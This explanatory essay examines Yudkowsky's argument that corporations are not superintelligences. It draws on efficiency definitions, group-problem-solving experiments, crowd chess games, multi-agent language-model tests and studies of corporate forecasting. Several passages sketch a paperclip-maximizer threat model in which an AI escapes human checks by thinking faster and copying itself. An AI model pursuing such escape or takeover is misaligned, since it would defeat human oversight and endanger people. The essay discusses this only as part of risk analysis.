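# Yudkowsky's argument that corporations are not superintelligences

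## The comparison between corporations and superintelligences, and Yudkowsky's answer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most people who use the word today mean a future computer system, but some writers argue that large corporations have long been superintelligences, because they pursue goals, do work that no single person could do and outlive their founders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, answered them in two articles on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI. He argued that people can often foresee a company's mistakes and that a company does no better than its best employee on many tasks, whereas neither would be true of a superintelligence.

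### What people use the comparison for

Some people who make the comparison conclude that corporations are the real danger and that AI is a distraction. Others conclude that superintelligent AI would be no worse than corporations, which humanity has survived and profited from. Still others note that societies keep companies more or less under control through law, regulation and competition, and suggest that similar methods might work on AI.

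The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that a corporation fits a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. It has goals, makes plans, keeps knowledge in its databases and in the heads of its staff, and reaches decisions through set business processes. It is also distinct from even its most powerful member, which is how Apple could fire Steve Jobs in 1985. Kuipers thought the risk from intelligent robots was very small but the risk from corporations was real. He feared that corporations would subjugate humans, not drive them extinct, and he did not think subjugation was inevitable. He did not credit corporations with superhuman minds, since he thought they have no conscience or imagination of their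 own and are far worse designers than individual people.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilization and covers the planet in strawberry fields to increase its output. Chiang wrote that such a machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. He argued that corporations lack it too, since the people who run them may have insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. He concluded that technologists who fear superintelligent AI are picturing their own companies, and said he was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

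The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted Chiang's point that corporations resemble superintelligent AI. Evolution, markets and future AIs are all optimization processes, he wrote, and such a process can have all the information about what people value and still ignore it. For example, the people at Facebook know that friends like to meet in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander denied, however, that a resemblance could show AI to be safe. He compared this inference to noticing how much a fusion power plant resembles a star and concluding that nobody will ever build such a plant. Several commenters objected that Chiang was using the fear of AI to write about capitalism, and that Alexander's rebuttal missed this point.

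*The UFAI among us* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), a post on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky published much of his work, described corporations as AIs made of people, and as poor ones because they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly. Benthall's *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, also posted there, made the stronger claim that many organizations already have more than human intelligence and work to increase it. Benthall had put the idea to Luke Muehlhauser, who for some years directed the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Muehlhauser replied that by superhuman intelligence he meant an agent at least as good as humans at nearly every skill humans use to reach their goals. Organizations beat the median person at digging oil wells, but they are not usually the best at composing novels or proving theorems.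 They also run on human brains, which have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse.

Benthall answered that only the skills relevant to an entity's own goals should count toward its intelligence, so a company isn't less intelligent because it can't compose music. Organizations have warehouses of computers as well as human brains, and with enough money they can buy more computers and pay for AI research.

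Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* uses the comparison to reassure readers. It calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been "a great force for good in the world", and predicts that the rise of sentient machines will look very different from the nightmare in films.

In a November 2025 talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because all of these have capabilities that individual humans lack. One of his examples was kaizen, the Japanese practice of giving factory workers selected information about the whole production process so that they can improve their own step in it. Weyl argued that if engineers design an AI apart from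 people, it lacks this kind of feedback, which makes it dangerous and less useful.

### Bostrom's definition and the three forms

Long before most of these exchanges, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people in almost every field, from creative scientific work to wisdom and dealing with others. Bostrom added that companies and the scientific community do not qualify, although they can perform a number of tasks that no individual can.

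His 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarized in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts for many people to work on at once. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

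Corporations most resemble the collective form, but Bostrom defined that form relative to present-day systems. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, the system's performance across many very general domains must vastly outstrip that of "any current cognitive system". Today's corporations are themselves current cognitive systems, so they fall short by definition. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, argues that corporations also lack the other forms, speed and quality. No number of employees could program an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded.

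A company can seem to react quickly when one of its employees does. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, a worker can step in at once. But *Superintelligence 5* points out that this reaction involves no more problem-solving than one person can do. Any contribution from the company came months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures and incentives.

### Two kinds of efficiency

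An outsider can't easily check whether a system meets Bostrom's definition. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky proposes a property that an outsider can look for. An agent is efficient relative to a person, within a domain, if it never makes an error there that the person could systematically predict. The agent may still be wrong, and the person may even suspect that it is, but the person can't predict the direction of the error.

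Epistemic efficiency is efficiency of beliefs. Let *q* be the true value of some quantity, *a* the agent's estimate of it, and E the average that a well-calibrated observer expects, given everything the observer knows. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to that observer if, for every quantity in the domain,

E(*a* − *q*) = 0.

The error *a* − *q* can be large, but the observer has no good reason to expect an overestimate more than an underestimate. Yudkowsky gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence may not know the exact number, but nobody should expect its guess to be 10% too high, because it could follow any reasoning that would reveal the overestimate to a human, and it would correct its figure.

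In the comments, a reader turned this into a proof by contradiction. The reader assumed that an AI corrects every bias it knows it has, and that a superintelligence is better than humans at predicting the remaining errors in its own estimates. If humans could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it. There would then be no error for humans to predict.

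The price of a heavily traded share is the closest everyday analogue to an efficient agent's estimate. According to the efficient markets hypothesis, such a price already reflects what traders know, so nobody can reliably forecast large short-term moves. Yudkowsky says that anyone who claims to be able to repeatedly predict 10% changes over one month in the share prices of S&P 500 companies (about five hundred large American firms) is mistaken. Prices do sometimes crash, which makes the earlier price look badly wrong, but no one could reliably have said so a month before. When a trader earns steady money from a simple method such as selling options, experienced investors suspect that the options will one day cause a loss that wipes out all the gains. Yudkowsky argues that a human who proposes to improve on an efficient agent's estimates deserves at least as much suspicion.

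Instrumental efficiency is efficiency of action. Write U(*S*) for how much of what the agent wants it can expect to get from strategy *S*. An agent that chooses *S* is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if

U(*S*) ≥ U(*T*)

for every strategy *T* that the observer can think of within the same domain. U measures the agent's own goals, whatever they are. A paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI that pursues one goal harmful to humans with great competence, could be perfectly efficient while it did things that everyone else found appalling.

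Suppose someone predicts that a paperclip maximizer will follow strategy X, which yields M expected paperclips, and a listener thinks of a strategy Y that yields N, with N > M. Then U(Y) > U(X), and an efficient agent that chose X would violate the inequality. So either the machine will not choose X, or Y has a flaw that the listener has missed, or X yields more than anybody expected. The listener cannot infer that the machine will choose Y, since it may have found some Z that beats both. Yudkowsky writes that in most conversations it is enough to reply that the machine would not do X because Y would produce more paperclips.

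Markets offer no precedent for this second kind of efficiency, because a price does not choose among plans. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market so that it designs a nuclear power plant at least as well as any critic could. Yudkowsky finds a restricted precedent in chess. An ordinary player should regard a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient relative to himself, so if one of its moves looks like a blunder, he should conclude that the move is better than it looks. When Yudkowsky wrote, a grandmaster with hours to think could still hope to find a real mistake. In Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, he suggests picturing an efficient paperclip maximizer as a time machine that always outputs whatever action leads to the most paperclips, which leaves no room for explaining its choices by habit or taste.

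### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky calls an agent "efficient" without qualification if it is efficient in both ways relative to all of humanity, across all domains, and he says such an agent is almost surely superintelligent. His argument about corporations needs the converse, that a superintelligence would be efficient, which he supports with the hydrogen-atom reasoning.

1. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.
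2. A mind of that kind would be efficient relative to humans: they could neither predict the direction of its errors nor think of strategies that would serve its goals better.
3. If a corporation were efficient in this sense, people could confidently dismiss any claim that it would achieve 10% more of its own goal by doing something differently.
4. People cannot confidently dismiss such claims.
5. So corporations are not efficient, and therefore they are not superintelligences.

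Premise 3 requires some measure of a corporation's goals. Yudkowsky suggests discounted future cash flows (the money a company will earn, with later earnings counted for less), but he thinks any reasonable measure gives the same result. An outsider might say that an airline would be worth a tenth more if it dropped certain routes. Listeners may doubt this, but they cannot dismiss it the way they would dismiss an uncle's boast that he can predict the price of General Motors shares.

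A company can fail this test even when its share price passes. Suppose every trader knows that a bad chief executive costs a company a tenth of its value. The price is then already a tenth lower, so a trader who holds a few shares can't profit from knowing this, and can't get the executive replaced either. The executive therefore stays, sometimes for years, and Yudkowsky notes that share prices commonly jump when the company finally dismisses them.

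Standard economic theory also does not predict that any known economic actor will be instrumentally efficient. If corporations were instrumentally efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear plant that any human can imagine by paying a corporation under a contract that tied its profit to the quality of the design. Economic history also contains many accounts of corporations making obvious mistakes. People accept these accounts, though they would disbelieve a report of a large, lasting and predictable error in short-run share prices.

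Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds an argument from the kinds of task at which groups do well.

6. On a task that does not split into parallel parts, a corporation performs at about the level of its best member, the person in it who would do best at the task alone, and often below that level.
7. Large-scale strategy is such a task.
8. So corporations do not greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains, and by premise 1 they are not superintelligences.

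Yudkowsky contrasts designing an airliner with playing the board game Go. Boeing can design a far better aircraft than any one of its engineers could, but a company the size of Microsoft in 2010 could have done little more at Go than pick its strongest player. He also mentions the online chess game that Garry Kasparov won against the rest of the world. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go, and that corporations often seem worse at strategy than their own chief executives.

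### What Yudkowsky grants to corporations and what he denies them

Yudkowsky begins the article on corporations by warning against the continuum fallacy, the mistake of denying a difference because no sharp line marks it. Corporations are cleverer than individuals in some respects, and superintelligences would be cleverer in more, so a reader could treat the two as alike and miss how far apart they are. To prevent that, he takes the thresholds that matter for AI one at a time. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, such a list is meant to predict which cognitive thresholds lead to which real-world abilities, rather than to provide neat definitions.

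| Ability | Does a corporation have it? | Yudkowsky's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at parallel tasks | Yes, far beyond any individual | Many paid people can each take a part |
| Skill at other tasks | From below human level to that of a very able human | The best member sets the rough limit |
| General intelligence, awareness of the big picture, action in the real world | Yes | Its members have all three |
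| Modelling people's psychology and deceiving them | Yes | Its members can do both |
| Finding options that outsiders could not foresee | Generally no | Its members think as other humans do, unless they know secrets of their field |
| Epistemic efficiency | No, except perhaps in narrow areas at very few firms | Hardly any firm runs a well-funded internal prediction market, where employees bet on outcomes so that prices pool what they know |
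| Instrumental efficiency | No | Nobody knows how to merge many people's strategic judgement into an efficient whole |
| Improving its own intelligence | Very little | It cannot redesign human brains, and crude attempts end in bureaucracy |
| Thinking faster than its members | No | Extra people do not speed up a serial task, whose steps must follow one another |
| Consistent pursuit of a single goal | Only in part | Its members have interests of their own |

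The last row concerns the charge that corporations are misaligned with human values. Yudkowsky accepts that some, such as tobacco companies, have behaved psychopathically towards the outside world. But even a tobacco company consists of humans who would balk at being turned into paperclips, and an executive may pass up a gain for the company for fear of personal legal trouble. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the greatest legal risks would receive only part of the benefit. Corporations do some things that are useful for almost any goal, such as protecting their own survival, but they don't do them reliably, and their executives are sometimes lazy in the face of competition.

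Corporations also face opponents of comparable power, including other companies, alliances of companies, governments, trading partners and an opinionated public. All of these consist of humans who think as fast as a corporation's own staff, and often just as well. Yudkowsky thinks a paperclip maximizer might escape these checks because it could think faster, improve and copy itself, and would actually want to kill everyone in its way.

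Yudkowsky argues that if these differences matter to the question, the slogan that corporations are superintelligences commits the noncentral fallacy. This fallacy applies a label to an atypical case so that people will judge it as they judge typical ones. He also calls the move reference class tennis, in which each side answers the other by choosing whatever category of past cases favours its own conclusion.

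In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky also criticizes the inference that superintelligences would be no more dangerous than corporations. He calls it a form of the "harmless supernova fallacy", named after the joke argument that a supernova cannot be much of a problem because people already live with thermonuclear weapons, which also release energy by fusion. He accuses people of derailing, which means changing the subject of a discussion instead of contributing to it, if they say that corporations are the real danger without first arguing that superintelligences would be harmless or are too improbable to worry about.

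## Can a group outperform its best member? Contests, models and experiments

Yudkowsky's contrast between Boeing designing an airliner and a Microsoft-sized company playing Go in 2010 depends on how far people can divide the work.

### Why an aircraft splits into parts and a game of Go does not

Once designers have agreed how an aircraft's wings, engines, controls and electronics must fit together, separate teams can work on them at the same time. Each team can hire people who know more about its part than any one engineer could know about the whole. AISafety.info gives two more examples of such tasks: designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once.

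In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A stone in one corner can decide a fight across the board much later, so a company can't split the board between employees and add up the results. Employees also can't work on separate moves at the same time, because nobody can choose move 50 before seeing move 49. Yudkowsky set his example in 2010, when the best Go programs still lost to top professionals, so a company could not win by buying software. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and within a few years anyone could download a superhuman Go program.

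Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, illustrates the difference between parallel and serial tasks with arithmetic. Ten people can add up a thousand numbers by taking a hundred each and then adding the ten totals. But if they have to simulate a thousand seconds of some process, whoever works on second 100 needs the result for second 99 first. Most real work lies somewhere between these cases. If a fraction *s* of a job is serial, *n* people can finish it at most

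1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times as fast as one person. When a tenth of the job is serial, ten people finish about five times as fast, and no number of people can finish more than ten times as fast.

A large company can therefore get through a lot of work without reacting quickly. Miles separates throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to deal with any one thing. A disk sent by post may carry more data per day than a dial-up connection, but the first byte takes days to arrive. Like the disk, companies have high throughput but also high latency. They cannot react faster than the people in them, and they usually react more slowly. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why companies stay controllable, since even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them.

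### Kasparov against the World

Chess resembles Go closely enough to serve as a test. Yudkowsky cites the game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, won against the World Team, which anyone on the internet could join. The game began on 21 June 1999 on Microsoft's MSN network, and Kasparov moved every 48 hours. Four teenage experts published recommendations, the public voted, and the team played the move with the most votes. According to Microsoft (1999), more than 58,000 people voted over the four months. The game ended at move 62, when 51% of the voters chose to resign.

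Voting alone would probably have produced poor chess. The former world champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of voters in 1996. The physicist Michael Nielsen reports in *Kasparov versus the World* that, on one turn of the Kasparov game, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. He credits the team's strength to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old expert who read the public forum, wrote to stronger players and kept a public "analysis tree" of possible moves and the best replies to each. The team played her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

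Many of the ideas came from other people. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) traces several moves to their sources. Krush found the 10th move, a new idea in a known position, while studying on an old pocket chess set. The 18th came from Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won the international chess federation's world championship while the game was under way. A forum member who called himself Yasha first suggested the 26th.

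The game was close. Kasparov said he often couldn't tell who was winning, and that the balance swung decisively his way only after move 51. Later computer analysis showed that the World Team could still have drawn at that point, and that it lost the game on move 54. Étienne Bacrot, one of the experts, had recommended a move that would have held the draw, but the voters chose the losing move that Krush had recommended.

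Nielsen concludes that a large group can solve creative problems well beyond the reach of any of its members. A chess player who commented on his essay disagreed, arguing that only a few strong players had mattered. He added that a day per move takes away much of Kasparov's advantage, since his opponents can look up openings and try out moves on a real board instead of calculating in their heads. At that pace, the commenter would have bet on three weaker grandmasters working together to beat Kasparov. But if he is right about that, a small group can beat someone better than any of its members, which would count against Yudkowsky's premise.

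Kasparov's win is weak support for the premise because he was not a member of the World Team. Testing the premise would require knowing how Khalifman, or whoever was strongest on the team, would have done alone at the same pace. Kasparov also didn't play entirely alone, since he consulted two other players, used computers and read the World Team's forum. The slow pace let different people study different lines of play between moves, which made the task partly parallel. A single game is also weak evidence of strength, because weaker players sometimes draw with stronger ones and occasionally beat them.

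Similar games have had mixed results. Magnus Carlsen, who later became world champion, drew with a crowd in 2002, when he was 11, and beat a Norwegian one in 2014. Viswanathan Anand beat around 70,000 players in 2024, according to Paul in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In 2025 Carlsen, by then the world number one, drew with a team of 143,000 in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). The game used randomized starting positions, so memorized openings were of little use. It nearly ended early, when 35% of the votes on move five went to a move that would have lost a piece and the sound alternative won by only 700 votes, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*.

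Counting Karpov's and Kasparov's games, the single player won four of these six games and drew two. The 2025 crowd clearly played far above the level of its average member, but the draw doesn't show that it played above the level of its best member, because it had five coaches, one of them a grandmaster.

### A team that picks its best idea

Miles also built a simple model of a team working on a task that people can't split up, such as finding a strategy. Each member proposes one idea, and the team keeps the best. The quality of each idea follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The expected quality of the best of *n* ideas is then

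100 + 20*m*,

where *m* is the expected largest of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws and 3.24 for a thousand.

| Number of ideas | Expected quality of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

In the video, Miles gives lower figures: about 107 for two people, 125 for a hundred and 135 for a thousand. These would fit a standard deviation of about 10 to 12, not the 20 he states. Either way, returns diminish quickly. With a standard deviation of 20, going from ten ideas to a hundred adds 19 points, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds only 15. Miles leaves viewers to work out the figure for seven billion people, which is about 228 with the same standard deviation.

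The model favors groups more than Yudkowsky's premise does. All the members are equally able, so even the best of them would average 100 working alone, and would match the thousand-person team's 165 only about once in 1,700 attempts. Miles accepts that such a team is superintelligent in a sense. But it can never produce an idea that none of its members could have had, a limit he thinks an AI would not have.

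He also names two ways in which the model overstates how well companies do. One is that it treats ideas as independent, although colleagues with similar training tend to think of similar things. If the qualities of any two ideas have a correlation of 0.5, the expected quality of the best of a thousand falls from 165 to about 146, roughly the same as for the best of fifty or sixty independent ideas.

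The model also assumes that the team recognizes its best idea. If the team's judgements of quality instead have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the idea it picks from a thousand independent ones has an expected quality of about 132, barely more than perfect judges would get from ten. Miles's example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee, which a commentator took for a mistake but turned out to be pretty much the winning move. If an employee had suggested it to a Go-playing company, the managers would almost certainly have rejected it. The World Team had the same problem judging Bacrot's advice on move 54. But crowds sometimes choose well without knowing it. Against Carlsen in 2025, the voters' 12th move left their side "demoralized", according to one of the coaches, and Carlsen realized only later that it was good.

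### Experiments on human groups

The team in Miles's model can only choose among finished ideas. People who talk to each other can also combine partial ideas and correct each other's errors, and psychologists have tested whether this lets a group outperform its best member. Among three people working separately, one will usually do better than average, so a group of three could beat a typical individual even if talking didn't help. Experimenters therefore compare each group with the best of an equal number of people who worked alone.

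Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, used this method with 760 students. Ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9 in a random code that the students had to work out. On each trial they proposed a sum in letters, such as A + B, and learned the answer in letters, such as DG. Two different digits add up to at most 17, so D must be 1. They then guessed part of the code and learned whether they were right.

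Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex sums. Pairs did no better than two people working separately, as Scientific American reported, and groups of five did no better than groups of three. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) also found that groups of three beat the best individuals on arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits.

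Groups did less well when they had to infer a general rule from examples. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately. The groups proposed correct rules only about as well as the second-best individual, but they matched the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence had already contradicted.

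The two kinds of problem differ in how easily one member can convince the rest. A member who solves the letter code can prove the answer by doing the sum, but when several rules fit the same examples, a member who has the right one may have no way to show it. According to the University of Oregon's *Group Problem Solving* lecture notes, groups working on problems with correct answers commonly adopt an answer once at least two members have reached it. A member who alone has the right answer can therefore fail to persuade the others, and groups generally perform between the level of their average member and that of their best. Problems solved by a sudden insight are an exception, since one member with the answer is usually enough.

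It also matters whether the group knows who its expert is. In its review of earlier research, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports that human groups reliably reach the expert's level when told who the expert is, but otherwise usually beat only their average member.

### Teams of AI agents

Pappu and colleagues then ran similar tests on language models. In most of them, four models discussed a problem for four rounds and voted on the answer. One task, taken from research on human groups, was to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire. The researchers gave one model the US Coast Guard's reasoning about each item and, in some runs, told the others which model was the expert. Even then, the team's ranking error was 59% larger than the expert's own. On two similar tasks, it was 74% and 82% larger.

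The other models tended to propose a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. Teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert on two of the three tasks, and larger teams did worse on all three. But because the teams compromised, a member instructed to wreck the ranking had little effect on the result. These tests used small models that were already old in 2026.

The researchers also tested teams that mixed stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with weaker ones, using 100 questions from each of five standard tests. Their main result is that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal that scores a point whenever at least one member has the right answer. But Yudkowsky's claim is about the member who does best overall, and the gap between the teams and that member is much smaller.

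| Test | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

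Teams that had to find their own expert roughly matched the best single model on four tests and clearly lost on the fifth. With 100 questions per test, differences of one or two points could easily be chance. Teams that were told who the expert was scored higher than the best single model on four tests, but the researchers chose the expert for each question based on which model had done best on it, which is help that no real team gets.

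Other work supports this. Pappu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Choi and colleagues, who found that when models debate and then vote, nearly all the gain comes from the voting. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) summarizes evidence that AI teams tend to gain on tasks they can divide, but can do worse than a single agent on tasks whose steps depend closely on one another, because they spend effort on communication and make coordination mistakes. This fits Yudkowsky's distinction between parallel and serial work, though the evidence is about current language models, which seem worse than people at deferring to an expert.

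### From small groups to a whole company

None of these groups had much in common with a company. The students worked in groups of at most five on puzzles with a single right answer. Groups of five did no better than groups of three, but we can't infer much from that about a firm with a hundred thousand employees, because no firm puts all of them in one discussion. A firm can choose three suitable people, give them computers and let them work for months.

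The chess crowds were as large as a big company, but they could cooperate more easily. Everyone saw the same board and wanted the same result, and nobody's salary or promotion depended on whose move the team played. In a company, an employee may push a plan because it will enlarge their own department.

Corporate strategy also lacks the provable answers that helped the students most. A manager who has found the best plan can't prove that it is the best, and the results may take years to arrive. The experiments suggest that a committee in this position will usually do worse than its best member. A company can let one person decide instead, but then its strategy will be about as good as that person's judgement, so it depends on having picked the right person.

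Yudkowsky's premise is too strong for problems whose answers are easy to check, where even three students working together can beat the best of three working alone. His argument can still hold, because it requires only the weaker claim that groups do not *greatly* exceed their best member on tasks that can't be divided. Neither the experiments nor the chess games contradict this claim. Miles's model comes closest to contradicting it, with its team at 165 and its members averaging 100, but much of that lead disappears when colleagues think alike or misjudge which idea is best.

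## How well do real companies predict and decide? Evidence from firms

Yudkowsky's other main premise is that people can often recognize a company's mistakes in advance. Many business blunders look obvious only in hindsight. A blunder supports the premise only if someone could have identified it beforehand and correcting it would have gained more than it cost. The company must also have wanted the extra money. If the owners care more about keeping control in the family, a less profitable plan may not be a mistake by their standards.

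Evidence of how well companies predict and decide has to come from their own forecasts and decisions, because a company's share price can be efficient even when the company is not. Arbital notes that the share price often falls after a company does something stupid, but a quick fall shows only that traders disliked the decision once they heard of it.

### Forecasts and internal prediction markets

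In an internal prediction market, employees trade contracts whose value depends on a later event. If a contract pays $1 when a product launches on time and trades at 60 cents, the traders together put the chance of an on-time launch at about 60%. Researchers can then compare the employees' expectations with those of the company's own forecasters.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, made this comparison at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a private conglomerate that refines oil and makes chemicals and paper. Cowgill had helped create Google's markets when he worked there.

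| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Traders | 1,465, from the whole company | 902, from relevant departments | 57 of 58 invited employees |
| Main subjects | Company goals, such as user numbers and launch dates | Weekly car sales and the appeal of new features | The economy, commodity prices and politics |
| Rewards | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for a few $100 gift certificates | Recognition for the best traders |
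| Market's mean squared error, compared with the company's expert | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% or 9% lower, depending on the type of market |

Mean squared error averages the squared forecast errors, so it exaggerates the markets' lead. The markets' typical error was about 15% smaller at Google, 14% smaller at Ford and 4% to 5% smaller at Koch.

Only Ford had official forecasts to compare with the market's. Its specialists predict weekly sales to plan purchasing and production. At Google and Koch, the "expert" was whoever had divided the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges when setting up a market, and that person may have put less work into the forecast than Ford's specialists did. Ford's comparison covered only 78 forecasts, and a gap in accuracy at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if the two methods were equally good.

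A second result from Ford has stronger statistical support and is closer to Yudkowsky's definition. Cowgill and Zitzewitz calculated which mix of the two forecasts best matched actual sales, and it gave the market's forecast a weight of 0.67 and the specialist's 0.38. So when the market's figure was below the specialist's, actual sales tended to be below the specialist's figure too. Someone who saw both numbers could have predicted whether the official forecast would be too high or too low. Few people at Ford could do so at the time, because the company kept its official forecasts from almost all the traders.

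Prices in these markets were also biased in predictable ways. At Google, contracts on finishing projects on time were overpriced by about 24 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for other biases. Employees who worked on a project, and their friends, made a disproportionate share of the optimistic bets. On the day after a 2% rise in Google's share price, contracts on good outcomes cost three or four percentage points more. At Ford, traders overrated car features that had only lukewarm support among employees. Koch's markets showed almost no bias, perhaps because its employees were betting on outside events rather than their own work. In the published version of the study, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) report that the biases generally shrank over time, as traders gained experience and the less skilled ones left.

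Google could have seen one of its errors well in advance and apparently could have fixed it easily. An executive told a company meeting that Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior manager for an important project, and that employees had bet heavily against success. The managers then changed their plan for the team and the kind of candidate they wanted, and filled the post that quarter.

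Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. Yudkowsky suspected something similar, writing that such forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also suggest more respectable motives. The managers may already have known about the problem and wanted to keep up morale, or they may have worried that employees would learn secrets that affect the share price. Google ran no markets on its advertising revenue because it had the same worry about secrets.

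Internal prediction markets still seem to be uncommon. In their 2013 study, Cowgill and Zitzewitz listed more than thirty other organizations that had tried one, but described businesses as slow to use them for decisions. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2026), a promotional article from the crypto trading firm Keyrock, calls them "still underused" and names eight companies, seven of which were already in the 2013 study.

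### Management advice in Indian textile plants

The best evidence about decisions comes from a randomized trial in which Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to textile firms around Mumbai (*Does Management Matter?*). The average firm had about 270 employees and annual sales of $7.5 million, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary from the research charity Innovations for Poverty Action. The factories ran day and night, their floors were often dirty and disorganized, and about a fifth of the workforce checked and mended faulty cloth.

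Consultants spent a month studying the plants of all 17 firms and gave each plant recommendations. Eleven firms, chosen at random, then received four months of help in adopting 38 practices, such as keeping the floor tidy, analysing defects every day and paying bonuses for performance. Defects fell by about half in the plants that got this help, and output rose by 9.4%. Productivity rose by about 17% within a year. The researchers estimated the extra profit at $325,000 per plant per year.

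The consultants named the mistakes before anyone knew the results, and they drew their list from practices already standard in American, European and Japanese factories. The gain was also large enough to meet Yudkowsky's 10% test. The 17 firms had 28 plants between them, so the gain comes to about 7% of an average firm's sales. Unless these firms kept most of their revenue as profit, their profits must have risen by far more than 10%.

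The firms in the trial, however, got expensive consulting for free. In the comments under Blattman's blog post about the trial, *Evidence of $100 bills lying on (Indian) sidewalks*, someone who appears to be one of the researchers wrote that a firm paying for the help would roughly break even in the first year and make money only from the second. Whether the consulting was worth buying therefore depended on how long the changes lasted. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The plants that had received the consulting had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors lacked time, but they were still well ahead of the control plants.

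According to IPA, many owners had never heard of the less common practices, and did not believe that simple ones, such as recording defects, would raise profits. So they do not seem to have been giving up profit for something they valued more. The recommendations alone do not seem to have convinced them, since the control firms received those too.

These firms were among the largest 1% of Indian manufacturers, but they are very different from the companies people have in mind when they call corporations superintelligent.

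### The same price in every store

Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow studied sales records from American food stores, drugstores and mass merchandisers in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019). Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although local incomes and competition varied widely. Shoppers in some stores reacted much more strongly to prices than shoppers in others, so a chain could in principle charge more where shoppers react less. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gave up about $16 million a year in profit by not doing so.

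That figure comes from a model, not from a trial in which chains changed their prices. Uniform prices may also be less foolish than they look. People in the industry told the researchers about managerial inertia, but also about the risk to a brand's image if customers discovered that they paid more than people in the next town. A single national price can also help a chain avoid the local price wars it may set off by cutting prices only where it faces a competitor. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) reports a Columbia Business School study of digital camera sales in 1,600 local markets, which found that national pricing can earn a large chain more than local pricing.

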